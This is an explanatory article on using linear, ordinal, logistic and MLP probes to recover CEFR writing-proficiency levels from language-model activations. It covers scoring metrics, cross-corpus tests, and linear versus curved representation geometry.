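# Linear, ordinal, logistic and MLP probes for recovering language proficiency from model activations

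## Reading a writer's language level from a model's activations

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of a text from the internal activations of a larger language model. Researchers have successfully used probes to look for syntax, sentiment and truth inside language models. Language proficiency, meaning how well a learner writes in a non-native language, is a harder target. It comes in degrees and shows in vocabulary, grammar and organisation, so there is no obvious reason to expect a model to store it in one place. Different kinds of probe also rest on different assumptions about how it is stored. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) fitted five kinds to the same learner essays in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, and their comparison is the main evidence on which kind suits a graded property.

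### From an essay to one vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens, a step called attention, and then transforms every token's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation at that layer, so a 300-token essay in a 36-layer model yields 10,800 activations. In the seven models that Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used, each activation holds between 768 and 4,096 numbers. They fitted probes at every fifth layer, because a property can be easier to read from an intermediate layer than from the last one.

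A probe needs one vector per essay, so something has to happen to the other 299. Last-token pooling keeps the final token's activation and discards the rest. This makes sense in a model with causal attention, where each token draws only on the tokens before it, so that only the last position can carry information about the whole text. (In practice the last token is usually an end-of-text marker, and the developers have trained the model to gather a summary there.) Mean pooling averages the activations of all T tokens:

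$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Averaging activations across tokens suits models with bidirectional attention, where every token draws on the entire text. The choice of pooling method probably matters when probing for proficiency. An average gives very little weight to one ambitious construction in a long essay, while last-token pooling depends on what the model learned in training to carry forward to the final token.

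To fit a probe, a researcher pairs each essay's vector with the essay's level in the corpus, then adjusts the probe's weights so its predictions match those levels as closely as possible. The large model's weights stay frozen. If they could change, training would teach the model to recognise levels, and a good score would not show that it had already encoded them. Even with frozen weights, a good score is not conclusive, because the probe learns from the labels and, with thousands of numbers per essay, can rely on anything that happens to correlate with level in the training texts.

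### What the levels measure

The labels come from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which has six levels: A1 and A2 for basic users, B1 and B2 for independent users, and C1 and C2 for proficient users. The Council of Europe, which publishes the framework, calls levels "a necessary simplification". Its Companion volume compares proficiency to a rainbow, a continuum that people divide into six colours to talk about it. It also warns that almost every learner's profile is uneven, for example stronger in reading than in speaking.

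Raters using the Council of Europe's *Written assessment criteria grid* (2003) judge writing overall and on range, coherence, accuracy, description and argument. Under coherence, an A1 writer links words with "and" and "then", an A2 writer can also use "but" and "because", and a B2 writer produces connected text that may still be jumpy over a longer stretch. Under accuracy, errors are rare at C2. Single constructions can also indicate a writer's level. *Exploiting the English Grammar Profile for L2 grammatical analysis with LLMs* (2026) cites "enough" modifying an adjective, a B1 construction that one would expect to find mainly in essays at B1 or above. An essay's label combines all of this into one grade, so a simple, correct essay and a more ambitious one full of mistakes can both be labelled B1.

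The grid's argument column is blank below B1, which causes trouble for probes. The scale therefore partly reflects the kind of text a learner writes, so a probe that only recognised argumentative essays would already get some levels roughly right.

### Why anyone wants the level from activations

The obvious use for an estimate of a writer's language level is grading. *Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment* (Allkivi, 2026) lists formal exams, course placement, instant feedback for learners and help for teachers with marking. None of these strictly requires activations, since a classifier can use counts of words and errors, as Allkivi's does.

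The case for activations is stronger where a language model acts as a tutor and has to write at the learner's level. The simple solution is to put the level in the prompt, but its effect fades during the conversation. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, ran four open models as both tutor and student, instructing the tutor to write for a learner at A1, B1 or C1. The A1 tutors wrote easier Spanish on average, but over nine turns the levels grew more alike in readability and message length, an effect the researchers named alignment drift.

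Building a measure of difficulty into text generation works better than relying on prompts. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025), a small classifier adjusted a Japanese tutor's choice of each next token. The share of utterances that learners found comprehensible rose from 39.4% with prompting alone to 83.3%, though only six students took part. *Ace-CEFR* (Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) describes how a difficulty model could similarly label a tutor's training data and filter its output. Both projects use a separate model to judge the text's difficulty. A probe could instead estimate difficulty from activations that the tutor already computes.

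A developer could also use activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model writes, to push the text towards a simpler or more advanced style. In its basic form, steering needs a single direction that corresponds to higher proficiency everywhere on the scale. If the encoding is curved or scattered, a probe may not provide such a direction even if it reads levels accurately.

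### A line, an arc or five clumps

Each essay can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in its activation. A level's centroid is the mean of its essays' points. There are five centroids because Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan merged C1 and C2 into one class, C+. They did this because C2 essays were scarce and came almost entirely from two corpora.

The proficiency levels might lie in order along a straight line, or direction, in the model's activations. An essay's position along that direction is a single number. The levels need not be evenly spaced, so the distance from B1 to B2 could be greater than the distance from A1 to A2.

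The five centroids might instead lie in order along an arc, with in-between essays filling the curve. A smooth curve or surface like this, along which a concept's value varies continuously, is called a manifold. Projecting it onto a straight line distorts the spacing. If the centroids are equally spaced around a half circle of radius 1, projecting them onto the diameter puts them at −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1. They stay in order, but the gap between A1 and A2 is now 0.29, while the gap between A2 and B1 is 0.71. If they are equally spaced around three quarters of a circle, no straight line in its plane keeps all five in order.

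In the remaining picture, the essays form five clusters with empty space between them. The clusters need not follow the order of the levels, so B1 could be far from the path between A2 and B2. If the clusters do lie in a row, both "direction" and "cluster" describe the encoding correctly. The rainbow comparison suggests that proficiency itself has no gaps, but it doesn't establish how a model encodes proficiency.

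### Scoring the predictions

The usual score in essay grading is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It measures agreement between predicted and true levels, corrects for chance, and penalises each error by the square of its size. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5,

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where O<sub>ij</sub> is the number of essays at true level i that the probe places at level j, and E<sub>ij</sub> is the number one would expect there after shuffling the predictions at random among the essays. Perfect agreement gives 1. Chance-level agreement gives 0, and so does a probe that assigns every essay to B1. QWK compares whole levels, so a prediction of 2.7 has to become a 3 first.

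Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each error by the square of its size in levels, so a probe that makes four small errors can score higher than one that makes a single large error. For example, a probe might grade ten essays, two at each of five levels, and get nine right but place one A1 essay at C+. That error spans four levels, so its penalty is 16. Shuffled predictions would have an average total penalty of 40, so QWK is 1 − 16/40 = 0.60. A second probe might instead swap one A1 essay with one A2 essay, and one B2 essay with one C+ essay. Its four one-level errors have a total penalty of 4, and the average for shuffled predictions is again 40, so QWK is 0.90.

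For each level, macro-F1 combines two shares: how many of the essays the probe placed at that level belong there, and how many of the essays that belong there the probe found. It then averages the results over the levels, counting rare levels as much as common ones. The score does not depend on how far off a mistake is.

| Predictions for ten essays | Exactly right | QWK | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
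| One A1 essay placed at C+ | 9 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Two swaps between neighbouring levels | 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Every essay one level off | 0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The bottom row is an extreme case: one B1 essay is placed too low and the other too high, the levels below B1 are swapped with each other, and so are the levels above it. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, cite a QWK of 0.70 as the accepted minimum for using automated scores alongside human ones, and a probe that never names the right level can exceed that. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, also found the metric unstable or misleading under some combinations of dataset size, class imbalance and score range. QWK is still the more sensible of the two scores for a graded concept, since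 calling a beginner advanced is a worse mistake than confusing B1 with B2. But the two scores can rank probes in opposite orders, so a claim that one probe is better should specify the metric.

A model can't reach a perfect score because human labels contain errors. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each rater's score as a true score plus random error. If the labels' reliability, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between essays, a model that predicts every true score exactly can reach a QWK of only about √ρ. A reliability of 0.81 therefore caps the score near 0.90. Agreement between two raters is lower than this ceiling because both raters make errors. In one of Uto's simulations, with scores from 0 to 10 and rater errors of about two points, agreement was 0.68 between the two raters and 0.89 between the true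 scores and the raters' average.

Agreement in practice varies a lot. In Kogan and colleagues' dataset of short English passages, the two main expert raters worked from a shared guideline and reached a QWK of 0.89, with 8% of labels more than one level apart. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies of language models as essay graders and found that agreement with human raters was mostly between 0.30 and 0.80, measured by a mix of QWK and correlation.

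### Held-out essays and held-out corpora

A probe's score also depends on which essays it is tested on. In an in-distribution test, the test essays come from the same corpora as the training essays. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan set aside 20% of their essays for this. In a leave-one-corpus-out test, the researcher excludes one corpus from training and tests the probe only on that corpus. With nine corpora, this takes nine rounds, each leaving out a different corpus.

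The stricter test is needed because proficiency level correlates with many other properties of a text. In the Italian part of MERLIN, a corpus of exam essays, 775 of the 806 texts are at A2 or B1. A probe that only detects Italian can therefore narrow the level to A2 or B1 for nearly all of these texts, which raises its score on an in-distribution test. Topic and task create similar shortcuts. In the Estonian exams that Allkivi studied, A2 candidates wrote personal letters and narratives, while C1 candidates wrote only argumentative texts. Allkivi chose linguistic features that depend as little as possible on the task. The best classifiers were about 90% accurate on held-out texts from the same set of exams, and some reached 80% on exam texts from 2010. Accuracy fell by around ten points even though this was a fairly mild change of source, with the same language and national exam system.

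The same errors lower QWK more when the essays' levels bunch together, because the chance term in the formula shrinks. If a probe places four essays in ten one level off but keeps the overall mix of levels right, it scores 0.90 on the ten evenly spread essays above and about 0.38 on the Italian essays. Part of any drop in QWK from the first test to the unseen corpus can therefore come from that corpus's narrow range of levels, even if the probe's typical error is no larger.

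Each of the five probes rests on an assumption about how the model encodes proficiency. The linear and ordinal probes can read only a position along one direction. The MLP regressor has a hidden non-linear layer, so it can also fit a curved relationship. The logistic probe and the MLP classifier have a separate output for each level, so they do not need the levels to form a single scale. The probe with the best score may not be the one with the right assumption, because a probe might score well for reasons unrelated to how the model encodes proficiency.

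## The case for a single direction: linear and ordinal probes

Language models appear to encode many other concepts as directions in their activations, so they may encode proficiency as a single direction too. The general claim that models encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis.

### Concepts as directions

The idea predates today's language models. In early word vectors, the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separate three claims about a concept such as gender: that the differences between matched pairs all point the same way, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding the concept's vector to an activation changes that concept in the output and no other. They prove that the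 three are connected, but only for two-valued concepts and only at the last layer, where the model turns an activation into a prediction of the next word.

For a graded concept, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) defines a property as corresponding to a direction if a text's projection onto that direction moves monotonically with the property. For proficiency, this means that better writing always lies further along that direction, though the definition doesn't specify how much further.

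It helps to see why a probe could read such a position at all. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a sum, in which an activation is the total of one vector for each concept present. An essay's activation would then be

$$h = p\,u + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

where p is the writer's proficiency, u is its direction, and the other vectors stand for topic, language, text type and so on. If a weight vector w satisfies w·u = 1 and is at right angles to every c, then w·h = p, and the probe reads proficiency exactly. The probe has to find that w from examples, which is where the trouble starts. If advanced essays in the training set are mostly argumentative, nothing in the data pushes w to be at right angles to the vector for argument. Park and colleagues give a similar example: if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for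 French could learn that as well.

There are theoretical reasons to expect directions. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its last activation with a vector for that word, so whatever affects the choice of word has to be available to a linear operation by the last layer. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) also proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-word probabilities or in none of them, which may help to explain why the same patterns appear in different models. But this theory mostly concerns the last layer. Experiments usually find the clearest directions in intermediate layers (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*), and nobody has a good explanation for that yet.

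Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models encode all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they encode some features that way. The strong version looks false, since researchers have found models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, but it doesn't tell us whether any particular concept is encoded as a direction, so we have to test proficiency separately.

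### The linear probe

With the levels numbered from 1 (A1) to 5 (C+), the linear probe predicts

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The direction of w is the line through activation space, its length sets how many levels a step along the line is worth, and b shifts the result up or down. Ridge regression chooses w and b to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

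over the n training essays. The first term penalises errors by their square, as QWK does. The second penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and roughly 4,800 training essays could fit the quirks of individual essays. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$w = (H^{\top}H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^{\top} y$$

Here H holds one essay's activation per row, y holds the levels, both have their means subtracted, and I is the identity matrix.

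Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan set λ to 1, the default in their software, for every model and layer. A fixed λ penalizes a probe more when the activations are small, because the probe needs larger weights to make the same predictions. This could explain some of the differences between models and layers. Tuning λ separately for each probe would have avoided the problem.

Numbering the levels 1 to 5 assumes that they are equally spaced, so that B1 is exactly as far from A2 as from B2. Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2017), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, show that rounding a prediction to the nearest level is the same as using cut-offs fixed at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The probe can stretch or shift the whole scale when it fits w and b, but it can't move one cut-off without moving the others.

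### The ordinal probe

The ordinal probe keeps the line and learns where to put the marks. One way to derive it is to imagine that a rater perceives an essay's quality as w·h plus some random error, and places the essay at level k or below if the result is under a threshold θ<sub>k</sub>. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the probability of that is

$$P(y \le k \mid h) = \sigma(\theta_k - w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

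Four thresholds separate the five levels. An essay whose score w·h equals θ<sub>2</sub> has a 50% probability of being at A2 or below. The probability of B1 alone is P(y ≤ 3) − P(y ≤ 2).

To fit the probe, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used software that minimises the all-threshold loss, which Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels* (2005), recommended for ordered labels. For an essay at true level y, the loss is

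$$\sum_{k<y} \ln\left(1 + e^{\theta_k - w \cdot h}\right) + \sum_{k \ge y} \ln\left(1 + e^{w \cdot h - \theta_k}\right)$$

A B1 essay should score above θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> and below θ<sub>3</sub> and θ<sub>4</sub>. Each threshold on the wrong side of the essay's score adds to the loss, so placing the essay at C+ gives a larger loss than placing it at B2. The alternative immediate-threshold loss counts only the thresholds on either side of the true level. Chu and Keerthi (2005) showed in *New Approaches to Support Vector Ordinal Regression* that, for a closely related loss, counting all the thresholds also puts them in the right order without an explicit constraint.

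This loss differs from the likelihood of the probability model above, but Pedregosa and colleagues show that both have the same ideal solution, in which θ<sub>k</sub> − w·h equals the log-odds that the essay is at level k or below.

The ordinal probe still assumes that every threshold shares one direction, w. The gap between the log-odds for two adjacent thresholds is therefore θ<sub>k+1</sub> − θ<sub>k</sub> for every essay, and the boundaries between levels are parallel. Pedregosa and colleagues call a condition of this kind "very stringent", and language levels could easily break it. For example, linking words help to separate A1 from A2, while C2 essays stand out for having few errors. If the model encodes linking words and accuracy along different directions, a single w would have to be a compromise between the best direction for the bottom of the scale and the best one for the top.

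### An uneven scale, worked through

Suppose the five centroids lie along a direction at positions 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the step from B1 to B2 is twice as wide as the step from A1 to A2. Suppose also that each level has the same number of essays, each essay lies close to its level's centroid, and the penalty is negligible. Least squares then gives ŷ = 1.19 + 0.76t for an essay at position t. The ordinal probe's thresholds are about halfway between neighbouring centroids.

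| Level | Centroid | Linear probe's prediction there | Linear probe assigns the level when t is | Ordinal probe assigns the level when t is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1.19 | below 0.42 | below 0.5 |
| A2 | 1 | 1.94 | 0.42 to 1.74 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| B1 | 2 | 2.70 | 1.74 to 3.06 | 1.5 to 3 |
| B2 | 4 | 4.21 | 3.06 to 4.38 | 3 to 4.5 |
| C+ | 5 | 4.97 | above 4.38 | above 4.5 |

The linear probe's three middle bands are all 1.32 wide, while the ordinal probe's bands vary in width. An essay at 1.6 is nearer to the B1 centroid than to the A2 centroid. The ordinal probe places it at B1, but the linear probe predicts 2.40, which rounds to A2.

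Even so, both probes assign every centroid to the correct level. They disagree over only about a tenth of the line between 0 and 5, and never by more than one level. A single double-width step therefore makes little difference to the grades, and equal scores from the two probes would be poor evidence that the steps are equal.

Threshold losses usually did better than least squares in comparisons on real data, but the margin varied. Pedregosa and colleagues compared least squares with a threshold loss weighted to suit squared error on nine standard datasets. The threshold loss did better on seven, by small margins that were statistically significant on three. Rennie and Srebro found a much larger gap on film ratings. Least squares was off by 1.33 rating points on average, while every threshold method they tried was off by less than 0.8.

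### Evidence that ordered concepts form a line

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, tested whether a model that learns an order will arrange the items along a line. The toy version used a one-layer transformer with about 50,000 parameters and 10, 15 or 20 made-up items in a hidden order. Singh trained the model only on neighbouring pairs, where it learned which item came first, and then tested it on pairs that were further apart.

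As the model learned to order the distant pairs correctly, the items' vectors moved towards a line. With 15 items, position along the line of greatest variation correlated at 0.96 with true rank. The model was also more confident about pairs that were further apart, as people and animals are in similar experiments. However, accuracy on distant pairs and the linear arrangement deteriorated with further training, and Singh took the measurements when accuracy peaked.

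Singh also proves why a line should appear. The proof assumes that the model compares items by their scores s = w·h, that neighbouring pairs must differ by at least some margin γ, and that training favours short vectors (the usual effect of weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters a little at each step). Any part of h at right angles to w makes h longer without affecting the score, so the best solution drops it and all the items end up on one line. Spreading the scores more than necessary also makes the vectors longer, so in the best solution every gap is exactly γ and the items are evenly spaced, as the linear probe assumes.

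The trained model spaced its items slightly differently, with the middle items bunched together and the end items further out. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, but the proof already includes that fact and still gives equal gaps. The training loss is a more likely cause. In the proof, exceeding the margin has no benefit, whereas the training loss always falls a little when a gap widens. Widening the last gap moves only one item outwards, while widening a middle gap moves half of them, so the end gaps are easier to widen. If something similar happens in large models, uneven steps are normal and the ordinal probe makes the better assumption.

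For the larger test, Singh examined the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model, for the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". For the digits, rank correlated with position at about 0.81, but only along the second-largest direction of variation, because "0" sat far from the other digits along the largest. The correlation for months was 0.41, which makes sense because December is next to January and a straight line can't place both ends of the year together. The correlation for sizes fell between these two, although Singh's summary ranks sizes as the cleanest case.

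This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Each test has about a dozen items, and in some middle layers the digit probe's predictions on left-out items were worse than guessing the mean. Ordinary text also constantly spells out the order of digits and sizes, while very little text is labelled with a proficiency level from A1 to C2.

Singh fitted a separate probe to each domain and found that the cosine between any two probe directions stayed below 0.2 in size at every layer, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. This may be the most relevant result for proficiency, because it shows no sign of a general "more" direction that might also encode proficiency. Small cosines are easy to get, though, since unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and so are noisy estimates from ten or twelve items.

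### Space and time

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) fitted ridge probes to Llama-2 models' activations for the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, to predict either latitude and longitude or a date. Each of the six datasets had roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model reached an R² of 0.911, so its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates. An MLP with 256 hidden units reached 0.926. Across all the models and datasets compared, the MLP never raised R² by more than 0.02, and it sometimes did clearly worse.

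That result showed that linear probes can read continuous quantities as well as yes-or-no concepts. But Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a model might encode only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then predict latitude quite well by weighting each country's direction by the country's latitude, even if the model did not represent latitude itself. Similarly, a proficiency probe could get a decent estimate of the level by adding up "written in Italian", "personal letter" and "uses subordinate clauses", even if the model did not represent proficiency itself.

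To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries, centuries or decades out of training. For each name, they measured the share of other names whose predictions landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did, so random predictions would score 0.5. On the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for world places when their country was left out, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures when their century was left out. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right place relative to other countries, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model does encode space, and that the probe memorises how to convert that encoding into human coordinates.

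They also fitted probes to only the first few principal components of the activations. As they added components, the probe's predictions reached the right order well before the right values. Order seems easier to recover than spacing, at least for places and dates, which again favours an ordinal probe.

### What a direction is good for

The linear and ordinal probes are both small. On the largest Qwen3 model in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's study, the linear probe has 4,097 parameters and the ordinal probe has a few more, while the MLP regressor has about 16.8 million, or about 3,500 per training essay. A small probe is less able to learn the labels by itself, although 4,097 parameters is still close to one per training essay.

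A linear probe's output is also easy to trace back to the text. If the essay's vector is a mean over its T tokens, then

$$w \cdot h + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot h_t + b)$$

With a linear probe on mean-pooled activations, an essay's predicted level is the average of its token scores, so a teacher or researcher can see which words raised or lowered it. This doesn't work with last-token pooling, which uses only one activation. It also doesn't work with an MLP, because the hidden layer acts on the average and the tokens' contributions no longer add up. The probe's individual weights are much harder to interpret than the token scores, because the numbers in an activation are correlated with each other and with things like topic.

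The direction matters most for steering. Adding c·w to an activation raises the probe's score by c‖w‖², wherever on the scale the text starts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a single direction as a "direct handle" on the output, but warns that directions can drift between layers and languages and are rarely exactly orthogonal to other features. Raising the probe's score does not guarantee that the writing will change. Park and colleagues' guarantee that steering leaves other concepts unchanged applies only to concepts that can vary independently. Proficiency may not vary independently of argumentation, since the Council of Europe's criteria for argument start only at B1, so steering a tutor's text towards C1 might well make it more argumentative. The seven models in the proficiency study produce embeddings, not text, so a developer would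 have to find the direction again in a model that generates text.

### What would count against it

A claim about directions can be falsified only if its terms are fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues propose naming the model, the layer, the feature, the set of texts and the largest acceptable error. The model encodes the feature linearly if some linear probe stays within that error on those texts. They treat whether the model uses the encoding as a separate claim, and testing it requires intervening on the activations.

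A good test of whether proficiency has a single direction would be to fit a probe only to A1 and A2 essays, then use it to rank B2 and C+ essays. If it does, the probe should usually score the C+ essays higher, even though its training data included no advanced texts. Failure would suggest that the scale is curved in activation space or that different features matter at each end. A milder test would leave B1 out of training and check whether B1 essays score between A2 and B2. Both tests should include several languages and tasks at each level, because otherwise the probe could pass by detecting the task instead of proficiency.

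If a non-linear probe clearly outperformed the linear one on unseen essays, that would also be evidence against a single direction. Similar performance would be weaker evidence for one, because a linear probe can succeed even when the encoding is curved.

A probe can have a low QWK on an unseen corpus even if it ranks the essays correctly, because it might place them all a level too high. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes similarly misplaced unseen countries while keeping their relative positions. This pattern would suggest a shared direction with a different offset for each corpus. Rank correlation within the unseen corpus can distinguish this case from a probe that has learned nothing transferable.

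A probe that fails completely may have been trained to predict the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. CEFR levels could have the same problem. If a model encodes range, accuracy and coherence along separate directions, and raters more or less add up the three criteria, a linear probe can predict the level from a weighted sum of those directions. If raters instead let the weakest criterion decide, no weighted sum gives the right level, and a linear probe will do badly on the overall level even though it could predict each criterion well.

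## The case for a curved manifold: MLP regression and curve fitting

On the manifold view, a model encodes a concept along a curve that bends through several dimensions, so there may be no single direction that tracks the concept's value across the whole scale. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for age, temperature, colour and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

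### Why a model would bend a scale

A curve may be useful because it lets the next layer extract more with a linear map. Much of the information passed between layers goes through linear maps, and if proficiency is represented along a straight line, a linear map can recover only the proficiency value, scaled or shifted. That is enough to measure how advanced a text is, but not how close it is to B1, because closeness to B1 has to be high in the middle of the scale and low at both ends.

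Suppose the model instead places each level z, from 1 to 5, at the point (z, z²), which lies on a parabola. The linear map 6z − z² then gives 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, with a peak at B1. Adding a third coordinate, z³, would make more functions linearly readable. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses this argument to explain why curves bend into more dimensions than they seem to need. In the paper's construction, where every encoding has length 1, making all polynomials up to degree p linearly readable takes p + 2 dimensions.

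The level z is still one of the readable functions, so a linear probe can succeed on a curved encoding. Modell and colleagues offer the argument as a working hypothesis. It identifies a benefit of a curved encoding but doesn't prove that training would find one.

### From distance in the concept to length along the curve

The central assumption in Modell and colleagues' theory, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, is that a concept's values and their encodings match one to one, and that small changes in one go with small changes in the other. Formally, a continuous, invertible map φ takes each value to a point on the unit sphere in activation space. The length of a concept's vector represents how strongly the concept is present, so only its direction encodes the value. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the encodings have the same topology as the values, so an interval becomes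 a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and separate values become separate points.

So the hypothesis predicts a curve if proficiency is a continuum for the model, and five points if it is five separate grades.

A further assumption concerns distance. For nearby values, the cosine similarity of two encodings is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. Since the encodings have length 1 and g(0) = 1,

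$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A short step of length d through the concept is therefore a step of length √(−2g′(0))·d through activation space. Adding up the short steps along a whole path gives the theorem:

$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta)$$

Here η is a path through the concept's values and γ is the matching path through activation space. Length along γ is proportional to distance in the concept, even where γ doubles back and the straight-line distance between the activations for distant values is small.

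Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, and on dates and colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model. The years lay along their curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but lengths along the curve didn't match calendar distances because the gaps between recent years were stretched. When the researchers measured distance on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, its correlation with length was 0.99. Ordinary calendar distance worked for dates, with a correlation of 0.97. The support for colours was weaker.

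A logarithmic scale for years is plausible, since people write about recent years in more detail than distant ones. But the researchers chose it after the obvious scale had failed, and some rescaling always makes the lengths match for an ordered set of points on a curve. The theorem can only be tested if the distances are known beforehand, and nobody has an independent measure of how far A2 is from B1. At best, one could assume the theorem holds and use lengths along the curve to estimate how far apart the levels are.

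### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give the most detailed example of a curve in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict the next break, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line, although its input is tokens.

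Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after an early layer for each value of this count from 1 to 150. The 150 centroids trace a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in its three main dimensions, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance between them. A linear probe on the same activations predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² from a linear probe doesn't show that the model encodes the count along one direction.

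The linear probe can still do well because a helix advances along its axis, so one direction can follow the count while the curve winds around it. The probe's accuracy did not reveal the winding. Gurnee and colleagues fitted 150 logistic probes, one for each count, and got a root-mean-square error of five characters. The linear probe's R² of 0.985 would correspond to almost the same error if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150.

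Two interventions tested whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Deleting it from one early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the other experiment, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the centroid for 42 from the activation, and added the centroid for a different count:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

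Swapping one centroid for another within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is good evidence that the subspace matters, but weaker evidence for a continuous curve, because the swap would work equally well if the model had 150 separate states.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension would not be enough to represent 150 counts. On a line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart, or the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard length, makes long vectors even less useful. A curve can keep all the vectors at similar lengths and separate them by angle.

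The other reason is that the model has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Certain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which would not work if the counts lay on a straight line. The rotation raises the cosine similarity between matching points from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1.

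Neither reason easily applies to proficiency. Five or six levels fit easily on one line. The embedding models in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's study also have no obvious use for comparing two levels in a similar way, though a tutoring model that matches its own text to a learner's level might need to.

### Circles, and what lies between the points

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular arrangements of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by searching for groups of related components in the activations. They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 143 of the 144 month problems.

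To find the weekday circle in these problems, they fitted a probe P that minimises

$$\sum_j \left\lVert P\,W h_j - \begin{pmatrix}\cos(2\pi\alpha_j/7)\\ \sin(2\pi\alpha_j/7)\end{pmatrix} \right\rVert^2$$

where α is the number of the day and W reduces the activation to its five main directions of variation. Both outputs are linear in h. The probe finds a circle because the researchers put a circle in the target, which they could do because they knew the shape of a week. Nobody knows the right target for proficiency.

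Engels and colleagues then replaced an activation's position on the circle with the position of another day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, so a model can have such a shape in its activations without being able to calculate with it.

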